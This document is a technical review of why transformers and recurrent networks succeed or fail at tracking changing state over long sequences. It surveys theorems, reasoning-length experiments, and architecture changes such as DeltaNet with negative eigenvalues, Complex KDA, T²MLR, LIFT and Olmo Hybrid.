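Negative factors are not enough to track shuffles. Shakerinava and colleagues studied diagonal networks whose memory consists of complex numbers, which an update can rotate as well as scale. They prove that one layer can track a group at finite precision only if the order of the group's operations does not matter. Each extra layer can keep one more order-independent count, so tracking shuffles of three objects takes two layers. No fixed number of layers can track shuffles of five objects, and the proof of this does not depend on any conjecture about circuits.

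The remedy is to let the update mix the numbers in the memory, for example by rotating them in three dimensions. Turning a book forwards and then to the left leaves it facing a different way than turning it to the left first, so a memory that rotates in three dimensions can register the order of updates. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a modified version of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear recurrent layer found in several recent language models. One layer of the modified version can track any finite group of three-dimensional rotations, including the 24 rotations of a cube, which behave exactly like the shuffles of four objects. Three layers can track any finite group.

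The table gives the number of layers that is enough for lists of every length. The transformer's number assumes that width and precision can grow with the length of the list.

| Network | Light switch | Shuffles of three objects | Shuffles of five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | A fixed number | No fixed number, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Mamba in its standard form | No number | No number | No number |
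| Diagonal network with complex numbers | 1 | 2 | No number |
| Complex KDA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Changing the architecture is therefore too vague a remedy for poor state tracking. Replacing a transformer with standard Mamba would make the light-switch problem harder, while changing the range of a few numbers inside an existing recurrent layer can make all three problems solvable. The theorems may still overstate what these networks can do. Siems and colleagues note recent work finding that linear recurrent networks are poor at correcting errors, so small disturbances to the memory can build up over a long run.

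### Writing the state down

A transformer can also get around its depth limit without any change to the network by writing out its reasoning. In the example with three variables, it could write "1 0 2" after the first swap, "1 2 0" after the second and "2 1 0" after the third. At each stage it only has to find its latest note and the next swap, and combine them. Every token it writes adds another pass through all its layers, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of its answer, whereas the fixed-depth theorem applies to a model that must answer in a single pass.

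Within a transformer, information from the last layer can get back to the first only through the token the model has just produced. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. One token can therefore hold the order of five objects, which takes about 7 bits, but a list of bookings would need many tokens. Their network passes back the probabilities of many candidate tokens along with the token itself, so more information can reach the first layer.

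Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer is still confined to TC0 if its chain of thought grows only logarithmically with input length. They conclude that adding layers is a more efficient way to track state than adding reasoning, since the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically. Extra layers can also reduce the amount of reasoning needed. A network whose layers can merge 64 shuffles in one pass needs to write a note only once every 64 shuffles, or 32 notes for a sequence of 2,048.

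The theory assumes that the model writes every note correctly. Over a thousand notes, even rare mistakes are likely to add up, as they are when a model copies a long address. The notes also have to stay in the context window. When a harness removes a model's reasoning between tool calls, it also removes the state, unless the model has written it elsewhere.

### Why copying is a different problem

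None of these limits applies to multi-turn recall. To copy a long web address, a transformer has to find its place in the original and write the next character, which takes a few layers regardless of the address's length. The network needs enough precision to tell positions apart, but 13 bits are enough to number 8,192 positions. No theorem described here prevents a transformer from copying an address of that length, so these results do not explain the zeros on ContractBench's recall task. Any architectural limit behind those scores would have to be a different one.

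Recurrent networks without attention can recall only a limited amount because their memory has a fixed size. A memory of m bits can take 2ᵐ different values. If each character of an address is chosen at random from 64 symbols, it carries 6 bits, so an address of 8,192 characters carries 49,152 bits. A network with less memory than that must store at least two possible addresses identically, so it will give the same answer for both and be wrong on at least one. A large network may have room for one such address, but any fixed memory fails at some length, and anything else the network has read also takes up space.

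The same argument applies to a transformer when its harness compacts the history. A 2,000-token summary, at 17 bits per token, holds at most 34,000 bits, so no model could write one that preserves every possible address.

Transformers and recurrent networks thus have opposite strengths, and an agent often needs both. *T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that requires both. The text begins with a dictionary that assigns a random four-character code to each of the 120 orders of five objects. A list of shuffles follows, and after each one the network must give the new order and look up its code. The traveller's agent has a similar job when it works out which ticket is still valid and then quotes its reference number. Cai and colleagues propose a transformer with an added recurrent path. In their tests it learned the task, while a plain transformer and a plain recurrent network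 of the same size did not.

### What the theorems leave out

A proof that a solution exists does not show that training will find it. Shakerinava and colleagues observed that multi-layer diagonal networks often failed to learn order-dependent groups that they could track in theory. Training can also find a method that works only on familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues found signs that transformers trained on parity had learned to count the flips and then recognize which totals are odd, so the networks made errors on totals that were rare in training. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is an open question which of the possible methods training tends to produce, and when.

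The theorems also use a stricter standard than most agents need. A network fails if it gives a wrong answer for even one list of shuffles, however unlikely that list is. Such a network could still be right nearly every time on the changes that airlines and warehouses actually make.

The theorems also don't cover the harness. An agent with a command line can write a short program that makes the swaps, run it and read the result, so its network needs no more depth for a million swaps than for three. If a state changes over several days, the agent can keep it in a file of notes, which survives compaction and can be reopened when needed. The agent can still make mistakes, such as cancelling a ticket and forgetting to update the file, but adding layers to allow the doubling method would not prevent them.

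## Experiments with longer reasoning and supplied state

In theory, a transformer can get around its limited depth by writing the state down as it goes. To study whether trained models do this reliably, researchers give an existing model more room to reason, or tell it the current state, and see which failures go away. If a failure goes away, fixing it did not require a different architecture, at least at the lengths tested.

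### A long task made of easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that is hard only because it is long. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports it. In one example, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it to −39. The prompt supplies every fact and the whole plan, so a wrong total reflects poor execution.

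Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ, the same calculation that applies to copying a long address. Solving for the length gives the horizon, the number of steps the model can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. The table gives other cases.

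| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely change a model's score on a benchmark of short questions, but it would make the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore understate the gains from larger models.

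The researchers first tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion on the task, with one word per turn and no reasoning. All but the two smallest models got nearly every first step right. Larger models in each family went more turns before their first error, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. Even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the model's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

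The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately, even over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add supplied numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Keeping the total is the state-tracking part of the task, and it seems hardest when the model has other work to do at the same time.

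### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

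When the history contained no errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Scale largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of errors. Even the largest models did worse as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

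Turning on reasoning mode removed the effect in Qwen3, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models were probably protected because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma 3 to think step by step did not remove the effect, so written steps alone may not be enough. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and their harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns. The experiment does not show which of these mattered.

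Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found the same dependence on past answers with an even simpler state. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records and numbered each one. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but it only had to add one to the number it had just written. In shorter runs of 200 steps, Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, about halfway through. In all 20 runs the model carried on from the wrong number and never recovered. When an exact reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

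Irrelevant text also disrupted the counter. When a block of it came before every record, all 20 runs had numbering errors, although the model still processed the records about as well as before. In a follow-up with the same distraction, 15 of 20 runs went wrong without the reminder and none with it. These results come from one small model, and the reminder came from a program that already had the correct answer. An agent that has written down the wrong date for the traveller's conference would have no such program unless its harness provided one.

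The rate of such failures in practice is hard to estimate. Sinha and colleagues reviewed labelled failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. These shares are probably too high, because their categories included overlong plans and repeated actions, which also have other causes.

### Reasoning within a single reply

The researchers also gave models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model they tested managed more than six words, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same network as V3 but further training in reasoning, managed more than 100. The last column below applies the horizon formula, so it assumes independent errors.

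| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | more than 100 | less than 1 in 450 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | fewer than 4 | more than 1 in 18 |

The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most useful because they have the same architecture and number of parameters, yet training and longer reasoning extended the horizon at least 25-fold. R1's result here also makes it seem even more likely that its score of zero on ContractBench came from trouble with tool calls.

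Depth limits do not explain why the models did so badly without reasoning, because a fixed number of layers can compute a sum. The models had evidently not learned to do so. Sinha and colleagues therefore added a harder version, in which each word stands for a two-by-two matrix and the model must multiply the matrices in order. Researchers generally believe that a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they could handle substantially longer chains with it.

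The researchers had Gemma 3 produce several short answers and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens as one long chain of thought. This improved accuracy only slightly, much less than the long chain did. The result fits the theory, because the model cannot build on its intermediate results across separate answers.

Qwen3-Next, which combines recurrent layers with standard attention, outperformed some larger attention-only models. This result favors changing the architecture, but the models also differed in training, so the comparison does not show that the recurrent layers were responsible.

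Reasoning helps only if a model can carry out each step it writes. Rezaee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both from 2023, understood a description of three people in a line but were close to guessing after two swaps. Telling them to reason did not help over ten swaps, after which GPT-3.5 was right 47% of the time and Mixtral 41%. Llama 3 8B also stayed near chance, unlike the larger Llama 3 70B.

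GPT-4o did not need to be told to reason, but it was probably writing out its steps anyway. Its replies were longer when there were more swaps, with a correlation of 0.85 without the instruction and 0.91 with it. For Llama 3 70B, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.79. GPT-4o had learned in training when to use a scratchpad, but it still seems to have needed one. The tests included at most ten changes, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

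### Counting, where reasoning hardly helps

The clearest contrary result comes from the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, in which Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University asked models to count identical items in lists such as "a, a, a, a". They defined Stable Counting Capacity as the longest list a model can count with an average error below 5%. All 126 model variants they tested, with tools turned off, lost count on lists far shorter than their context windows. Dai and Fan concluded that larger models, more training and longer reasoning would not be enough, and that major improvements would need "architectural support". Their examples included recurrence, which changes the network, and external memory, which a harness can provide.

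The expanded version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), covers 205 models and defines counting capacity more strictly, as the length up to which a model gives the exact number more often than not. The median is 50 items and the highest is 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose only from 27 among models released in 2024 to 56 among those released in 2026, although the median context window grew from 128,000 to a million tokens.

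Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622 with reasoning on, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 156 and Claude Opus 5 only 132. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the newest OpenAI family in the study, reached 96, less than GPT-5.4. If all these models are transformers, a failure at 132 items is not a limit of transformers in general, because an older model counted nearly five times as far. Size seems to help, since larger models tended to count further across the 103 models with published parameter counts, with a correlation of 0.69.

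Dai and Fan compared the same model with reasoning off and with reasoning on at medium effort. In the 77 pairs where the setting was confirmed to work, the median change in capacity was zero, and the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some reasoning runs stopped at the limit of 8,192 output tokens, and raising the limit fourfold for those models increased the overall median gain from zero to one item. Higher reasoning effort might do better, but much of the reasoning was not really counting. One model, for example, listed numbers up to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning.

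The same models do much better when they can write down where they are. Claude Sonnet 5 counts only 89 identical items, but it can follow a chain of 299 links from one word to the next and keep a running total through at least 320 updates. Dai and Fan also tested 33 models on a history of swaps among four objects, 13 of them with reasoning both off and on. Reasoning lengthened the history that 12 of the 13 could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. A model can write "after the swap of the red and blue balls, red is in the second box" and later find that swap in the text, but it cannot write a useful note about the 37th "a" because nothing distinguishes it from the 36th.

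Dai and Fan's experiment on Gemma 4 26B suggests how reasoning helps with swaps. They replaced part of the model's internal state at the end of one history with the corresponding part from another. When the model had to answer immediately, its answers often shifted toward the other history. With reasoning on, it reread the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

Most of what an agent tracks is more like the swaps than the identical items, because bookings have reference numbers and messages have senders and dates. An agent that needs to count a long list can usually run a one-line program, which the test did not allow. Dai and Fan's best evidence that counting still matters for agents is its link to METR's time horizon, an estimate of the length of task that a model can complete. Across 24 models, the two have a partial correlation of 0.74 after controlling for general ability. Dai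 and Fan found this link by screening 66 benchmarks. It survives a correction for that screening, but 24 models is a small sample. They now call the importance of counting for long tasks a hypothesis, and describe recurrence or external memory as one route to a larger capacity.

Their copying test bears more directly on multi-turn recall. They told two models to copy a list of identical items into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied lists of up to 420 items exactly, and Claude Sonnet 5 lists of up to 448. On longer lists, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 items and Claude repeated some. Recent models can therefore still fail at exact copying when the list is long enough. A signed web address should be easier to copy, because its characters vary and the model can use them to keep its place, so its limit may differ.

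### What supplying the state can fix

In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) told models the state in three simple games, instead of leaving them to work it out, and measured how much success rates rose. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by position, and each deletion shifts the positions of the items after it. In TreeWorld, it searches a tree for a particular value by asking for the branches below one point at a time. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid without stepping into holes.

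Before each move, the researchers could give the model an exact statement of the current state, a hint about the next step in a perfect plan, or both. When they supplied the state, they could also delete the earlier history. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning but did not use their built-in reasoning mode, because long reasoning had hit token limits in early trials.

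Giving the agent perfect state information helped most in TreeWorld, probably because the agent often has to return to a branch it left unexplored many moves earlier. It made little difference in GridWorld, where a plan was more useful. In ListWorld, deleting the history helped most. State tracking is therefore a bottleneck only in some tasks.

Larger models gained more from perfect state than smaller ones. Rakhsha and colleagues gave the larger models longer tasks so that all sizes started from about the same success rate. Longer tasks involve more to track, which may explain the difference, but scaling to 32 billion parameters did not remove the problem. Deleting the history helped the 4B and 8B models and hurt the 14B and 32B models. GPT-4o also appeared to do worse without the history on ListWorld. A harness designed for a small model may therefore hold back a larger one.

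*Debugging code world models* (2026) tests a transformer that predicts what a program will do, line by line, on shuffles of five variables. The model writes out all the variables after each swap. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 swaps, usually because it had written down the wrong swap and then applied it. When the researchers supplied the correct swaps, it was still right 90% of the time at 128 swaps. The failures were closer to poor recall of the program than to poor state tracking.

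*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which a model has every relevant fact right but still chooses the wrong action. Fourteen fast models, which act without long deliberation, all failed in this way on the same 141 situations, and better state tracking could not have prevented those failures. GPT-6.1, which deliberates first, chose correctly in 88% of all the situations in the comparison but in only 40% of those 141.

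Reasoning also cannot recover information that has left the context window. In one test in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an agent needs the first and fifth of a series of earlier results, but only the fifth is still in its context. GPT-5.6, with reasoning on, answered 3090 instead of 6392 without mentioning that the first result was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that the first result was gone but continued without it. It would have been better to ask for the result again or stop, and developers could train models to do either.

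### Repair or postponement

Some researchers conclude from results like these that reasoning fixes state tracking and makes a new architecture unnecessary. Others think it only delays the failure. Finding the length at which a model fails cannot settle this disagreement, because the horizon formula implies that every system that makes occasional errors fails at some length, including a recurrent network designed to track state. The rate at which that length grows as models improve is better evidence. So far it has grown a lot for states that a model can describe in words and very little for lists of identical items.

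The success rate a user needs matters just as much. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2,176 steps at 80% success but only about 98 at 99%. Few people would let an agent book their travel if it got one trip in five wrong, so even a very long horizon at 80% success may not be enough for unattended work. But the formula assumes that a model never corrects its mistakes. A model that rereads the record can, so its real horizon may be much longer than its error rate implies.

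Rereading adds reasoning that takes up space in the context window. When Sinha and colleagues told Gemma 3 to recheck its total at every turn, it did better at first, but it filled its window sooner and its performance collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. For a long enough task, an agent would have to discard some of its reasoning and keep only the results.

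There is less evidence on newer models, and it mixes state tracking with other skills. *LongDS-Bench*, a set of long data-analysis tasks from May 2026, finds that agents' accuracy falls by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. Agents are fairly good at building up an analysis but do worse when asked to revise it or return to an earlier version. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

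GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than any Sinha and colleagues tested, also does worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates a chain of physical events. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones, though its score fell much less when it ran in Codex. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had a similar drop, to about a fifth, when it ran in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Lost state is only one possible cause of these declines, because longer chains also give the code more chances to go wrong.

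## Training experiments with changed networks

Longer reasoning and supplied state can help a model without changing its network. Other researchers change the network, train it, and compare it with a transformer of about the same size. Their experiments can show whether training finds the solutions that the theorems allow, and whether the changed network is a better language model.

### Letting a memory swap its contents

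DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, edits its memory along one direction at a time. At each token, it computes a number β from the token and subtracts β times the part of the memory that lies along that direction. For example, the memory might hold the numbers 3 and 7, and the direction might represent the difference between them. If β is 1, the difference disappears and both numbers become 5, so the original numbers can't be recovered. If β is 2, the numbers swap places, and the same update would swap them back.

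The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can blend two numbers but not swap them. Grazzi and colleagues let β rise to 2. At β = 2, the update multiplies the difference between the numbers by −1, which is the kind of negative eigenvalue the theorems require. They made the equivalent change to simpler Mamba-type networks and trained them on the light-switch problem with up to 40 flips. On lists of 40 to 256 flips, networks with the original range did no better than guessing, while those with the extended range got every answer right.

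Grazzi and colleagues also trained modified DeltaNet and Mamba models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text. The modified models did about as well as the originals on language tests, and the modified DeltaNet was better at predicting code and mathematics. The change therefore has little downside, but its effect was much smaller on ordinary language than on the light-switch task.

### Following variables through a program

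Most shuffle tests give a network a list of shuffles and, during training, the correct arrangement after each one. Language models instead learn by predicting the next token of text that seldom gives the state explicitly. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) therefore recasts the test as records of interactive Python sessions, in which some lines shuffle the variables and others print one of them. For example, a session might set a, b and c to 0, 1 and 2, swap a and b, and then print a. The next token is 1, which a network can predict reliably only if it has tracked the swap. Each print shows a single variable, because printing all of them would let the network ignore everything earlier.

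The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small transformer, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. It could learn simple swaps when a print followed every command, but its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between prints grew to four commands. When each command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model never learned the task.

They then trained three 280-million-parameter networks from scratch: a transformer, the original DeltaNet and DeltaNet with the extended range. The training sessions had 8 to 64 commands, with a print after every one to eight commands. They tested the networks on sessions of 128 commands with a print after every 16. Only the extended DeltaNet tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs.

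The original DeltaNet's failure makes this result more convincing, because the two DeltaNets had the same size and training data and differed only in the range of β. The gain must therefore come from that range. In the twelfth layer of the successful network, one head (one of several memories that a layer updates in parallel) set β to about 2 on nearly every command. Restricting that head to the original range sharply reduced accuracy, and restricting any other head in the layer made no difference. The network had therefore learned the swap mechanism in that one head.

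The transformer's failure is weaker evidence about larger transformers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 29 layers are enough to follow 64 shuffles in one pass. Qwen3-0.6B has 28, so it was working near the limit of what its depth allows. A model with 80 layers would be far from that limit. The test also requires the network to predict each printed value immediately, but an agent could write the values down as it went. Siems and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions leave out much of real code, including its branches and loops, and that better scores on synthetic tests have so far brought only modest gains in language-model evaluations.

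### When the network cannot see what happened

In these sessions the network has access to every change. In real programs, a change may depend on a random number, hidden data or the reply from an outside service. For example, when the booking system answers only "submitted", the traveller's agent has to allow for both outcomes until it can check.

Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent networks have particular trouble with this. Suppose the memory holds, for each of three variables, the probability of each value it might have. A program tosses a coin and swaps b and c on heads. It then prints b, which still has its old value, so there was evidently no swap and c must have its old value too.

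After the coin toss, the probability of the old value is ½ for both variables. The print gives b directly, so the network can reset that entry to 1. It can correct c only by ruling out the other possibility and scaling the remaining probability back up. The right scaling depends on what the memory already holds, but a linear update can use only factors computed from the current token. The entry for c therefore stays at ½, then falls to ¼ and ⅛ as this repeats. The network can allow for the shrinkage when it reads the memory, but after about 25 rounds, 16-bit arithmetic rounds the entry to zero and the information is lost.

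A network with a non-linear update could rescale the entry each time. The researchers argue this from analysis and did not report training a non-linear network on the task. A linear network might also avoid the problem by storing its memory in some other form. The researchers also point out that a complete report of the state removes the difficulty, because the network can replace its memory with the report. For the traveller, a tool that lists every ticket held would do this for a linear network, a non-linear network or a transformer, provided the agent called it.

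### A non-linear memory large enough for language

Older non-linear recurrent networks can follow shuffles but are poor language models. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, blame the small size of their memories. In those networks the memory is a single list of numbers, and making the list longer quickly increases the number of parameters. M²RNN uses a table of numbers, H, and updates it in two steps:

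Z = tanh(H·W + k·vᵀ)

H′ = f·H + (1 − f)·Z

W is a matrix that is fixed after training. The vectors k and v come from the current token, and multiplying them fills a whole table with new information using few parameters. The function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1, which makes the update non-linear and stops the memory from growing without limit. The factor f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept.

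Mishra and colleagues trained several recurrent networks on lists of 128 shuffles of three objects and tested them on lists of up to 512. M²RNN and an older non-linear network, the GRU, were right at least 99.5% of the time at every length. Gated DeltaProduct, a linear network that can solve the problem in theory, was nearly perfect up to 256 but did worse on longer lists. This is consistent with the concern that small errors build up in linear networks. However, transformers can also handle shuffles of three objects, so the test does not show an advantage over them.

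M²RNN's non-linear update makes training slow, so Mishra and colleagues put M²RNN layers into hybrids, which combine recurrent and attention layers. In a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.4 to 0.5 points compared with a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting factor to DeltaNet. Replacing only one recurrent layer with an M²RNN layer gave similar accuracy and slowed training by at most 6%. Models with this single layer also scored up to 8 points higher than other hybrids on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. These gains are over other recurrent designs, so they help in choosing a recurrent layer but are weaker evidence on whether a developer should leave the transformer.

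### Making a rotation from two reflections

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) also builds on DeltaNet. Before each edit, it multiplies every number in the memory by its own factor between 0 and 1. Complex KDA, from Siems and colleagues, lets these factors run from −1 to 1 and lets β rise to 2. A factor of −1 reflects the memory, and so does an edit with β equal to 2. If the two mirrors are 60 degrees apart, the reflections together rotate the memory by 120 degrees, and three such rotations return it to where it started. The network can therefore follow three objects as they move around a circle, with almost no loss of speed.

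The researchers trained one-layer models on lists of up to 32 shuffles and reported the best of three runs. With three objects, Complex KDA continued to work on longer lists. It also did well with four, though its accuracy fell as the lists grew. KDA with only one of the two ranges extended did far worse. With five objects, the researchers used only the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps. A proof shows that one layer can track these, but ordinary training did not find the solution. A smaller model learned it when the researchers started its parameters near the known solution, but nobody has a known solution to start from for booking systems.

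They also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. The hybrids use one attention layer for every three recurrent layers. Scores in the table are percentages. The general score averages nine tests of language and common sense, and the other scores measure how well a model finds facts in passages (SQuAD), web pages (SWDE) and regulatory documents (FDA).

| Model | General | SQuAD | SWDE | FDA |
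|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 54.1 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| Complex KDA | 54.1 | 39.7 | 48.4 | 31.5 |
| KDA with attention | 53.9 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Complex KDA with attention | 54.4 | 37.8 | 63.9 | 58.9 |

The ability to follow rotations made almost no difference to the general score. Attention made little difference to it either, but roughly doubled the FDA score. General language tests are therefore a poor guide to recall, and removing attention from an agent's network based on them could make the agent much worse at finding a reference number. Among the hybrids, Complex KDA did worse than KDA on all three recall tests. These differences may be due to chance, but better state tracking does not appear to improve recall.

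### Feeding a transformer's results back into it

T²MLR and LIFT keep the transformer's attention and add a path from deep layers to shallow ones. In an ordinary transformer, layer 13 can use only what earlier layers computed for previous tokens. T²MLR mixes the output of layer 18 at the previous token into the input of layer 13 at the current one, along with a running record from earlier tokens. Layer 13 can then build on a result that took 18 layers to compute.

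Cai and colleagues tested T²MLR on the task that combines shuffles of five objects with a dictionary lookup. All the networks had four layers and trained on lists of up to 32 shuffles. The transformer and recurrent network trained for 400,000 steps, and T²MLR for 150,000. Only T²MLR learned the task, with nearly perfect answers up to 32 shuffles and partial success up to 48. However, a four-layer transformer using the doubling method can follow at most 16 shuffles, so it had too few layers to solve the longer training lists that way.

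Training such a network is awkward because developers normally process all the tokens of a text at once, and the output of layer 18 at the previous token does not yet exist when layer 13 needs it. Cai and colleagues start with a pass that has no feedback, use its outputs as a first guess, and rerun the middle layers 16 times to improve the guess. This makes training two to four times slower. At 135 million parameters, T²MLR averaged 44.1% on seven language tests, compared with 42.8% for a transformer trained on the same text. But a transformer given the same training time could overtake it. After training, T²MLR adds at most about 8% overhead per token.

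The most practical experiment added the feedback path to an already trained model with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained it briefly on mathematics. The model scored 39.9% on school-level problems and 18.0% on harder ones, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% for an identical model given the same extra training without the feedback path. Developers could therefore try the change without building a new model, although nobody has shown that it works on a model strong enough to be a good agent.

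LIFT, from Tirosh and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes. At each token, it takes the model's probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens, averages those tokens' internal representations, weighted by probability, and combines the result with the next input. During training, a teacher model supplies these probabilities in advance, so the model can still process all positions at once. In the last tenth of training, the model switches to its own probabilities, because the teacher won't be available when people use it.

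The state-tracking test used models with two layers and about 2 million parameters, on lists of up to 16 shuffles of five objects. Even with eight times the usual training, the plain transformer solved only lists of up to 6 shuffles and could only guess on lists of 12 or more. Tirosh and colleagues then trained a LIFT model slowly, one position after another, and it solved every length up to 16. They used this model as the teacher for a second LIFT model, which trained in parallel. The second model also worked on lists longer than those in its training range, with 96% accuracy on lists of 32 and 65% on lists of 64.

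A LIFT model solved every list of 12 shuffles and half the lists of 16 after learning from a plain transformer that solved only 3% of the lists of 12. This is probably because the transformer is right about the first six or so shuffles and the LIFT model can follow about six more from there. The LIFT model did not learn a general method, and it failed on lists longer than those in training.

The advantage is much smaller in larger models. The table shows models with a billion parameters. Lower scores are better for perplexity and for arithmetic, which is measured by the number of bits a model needs to encode the right answer.

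| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity | Arithmetic | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 107 billion | 18.81 | 1.99 | 52.5% |
| Transformer, same tokens | 107 billion | 19.79 | 2.03 | 50.5% |
| Transformer, same computing power | 152 billion | 19.17 | 2.07 | 51.6% |
| Transformer, same teacher | 107 billion | 19.40 | 1.95 | 52.0% |

With equal computing power, LIFT's perplexity was about 2% lower. On arithmetic, which should benefit most from a running state, a plain transformer that learned from the same teacher did slightly better than LIFT, so the teacher may account for part of LIFT's gain. Tirosh and colleagues trained each of the larger models only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

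LIFT was also compared with T²MLR at 135 million parameters, with equal compute for both. Perplexity was 18.04 for LIFT, 18.02 for a plain transformer and 19.92 for T²MLR. So far, spending extra compute on training the plain transformer works about as well as spending it on a changed design.

LIFT also poses a problem for agents, which read much more than they write. The network gets the full benefit of feedback when it processes text one token at a time. When it reads a prompt in parallel, as models normally do, it gets no feedback and performs about as well as an ordinary transformer. Tirosh and colleagues found that a few extra passes over the prompt recover much of the gain, but even a few would take a lot of computation for an agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool results.

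### Hybrids that companies already use

The closest comparison at a larger scale is between two models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three of every four attention layers in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, using nearly the same procedure as for Olmo 3. It reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens.

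They also devised a task that requires both abilities. The model reads a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in the list, followed by many swaps of the variables, and must give the bit that one of them points to after the swaps. Among the small networks they trained, the transformer could look up a bit but lost track of the swaps, the recurrent network followed the swaps but failed to look up bits in long lists, and the hybrid did both.

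Ordinary benchmarks provide weaker evidence of better state tracking. The theory suggests that the hybrid should be good at following code. After training for long texts, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on one group of coding tests (32.4 to 30.9) but lower on another that the developers had held back (16.8 to 17.7). Its clearest advantage was on RULER, which mostly tests finding information in long texts.

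| Model | Method of extending to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

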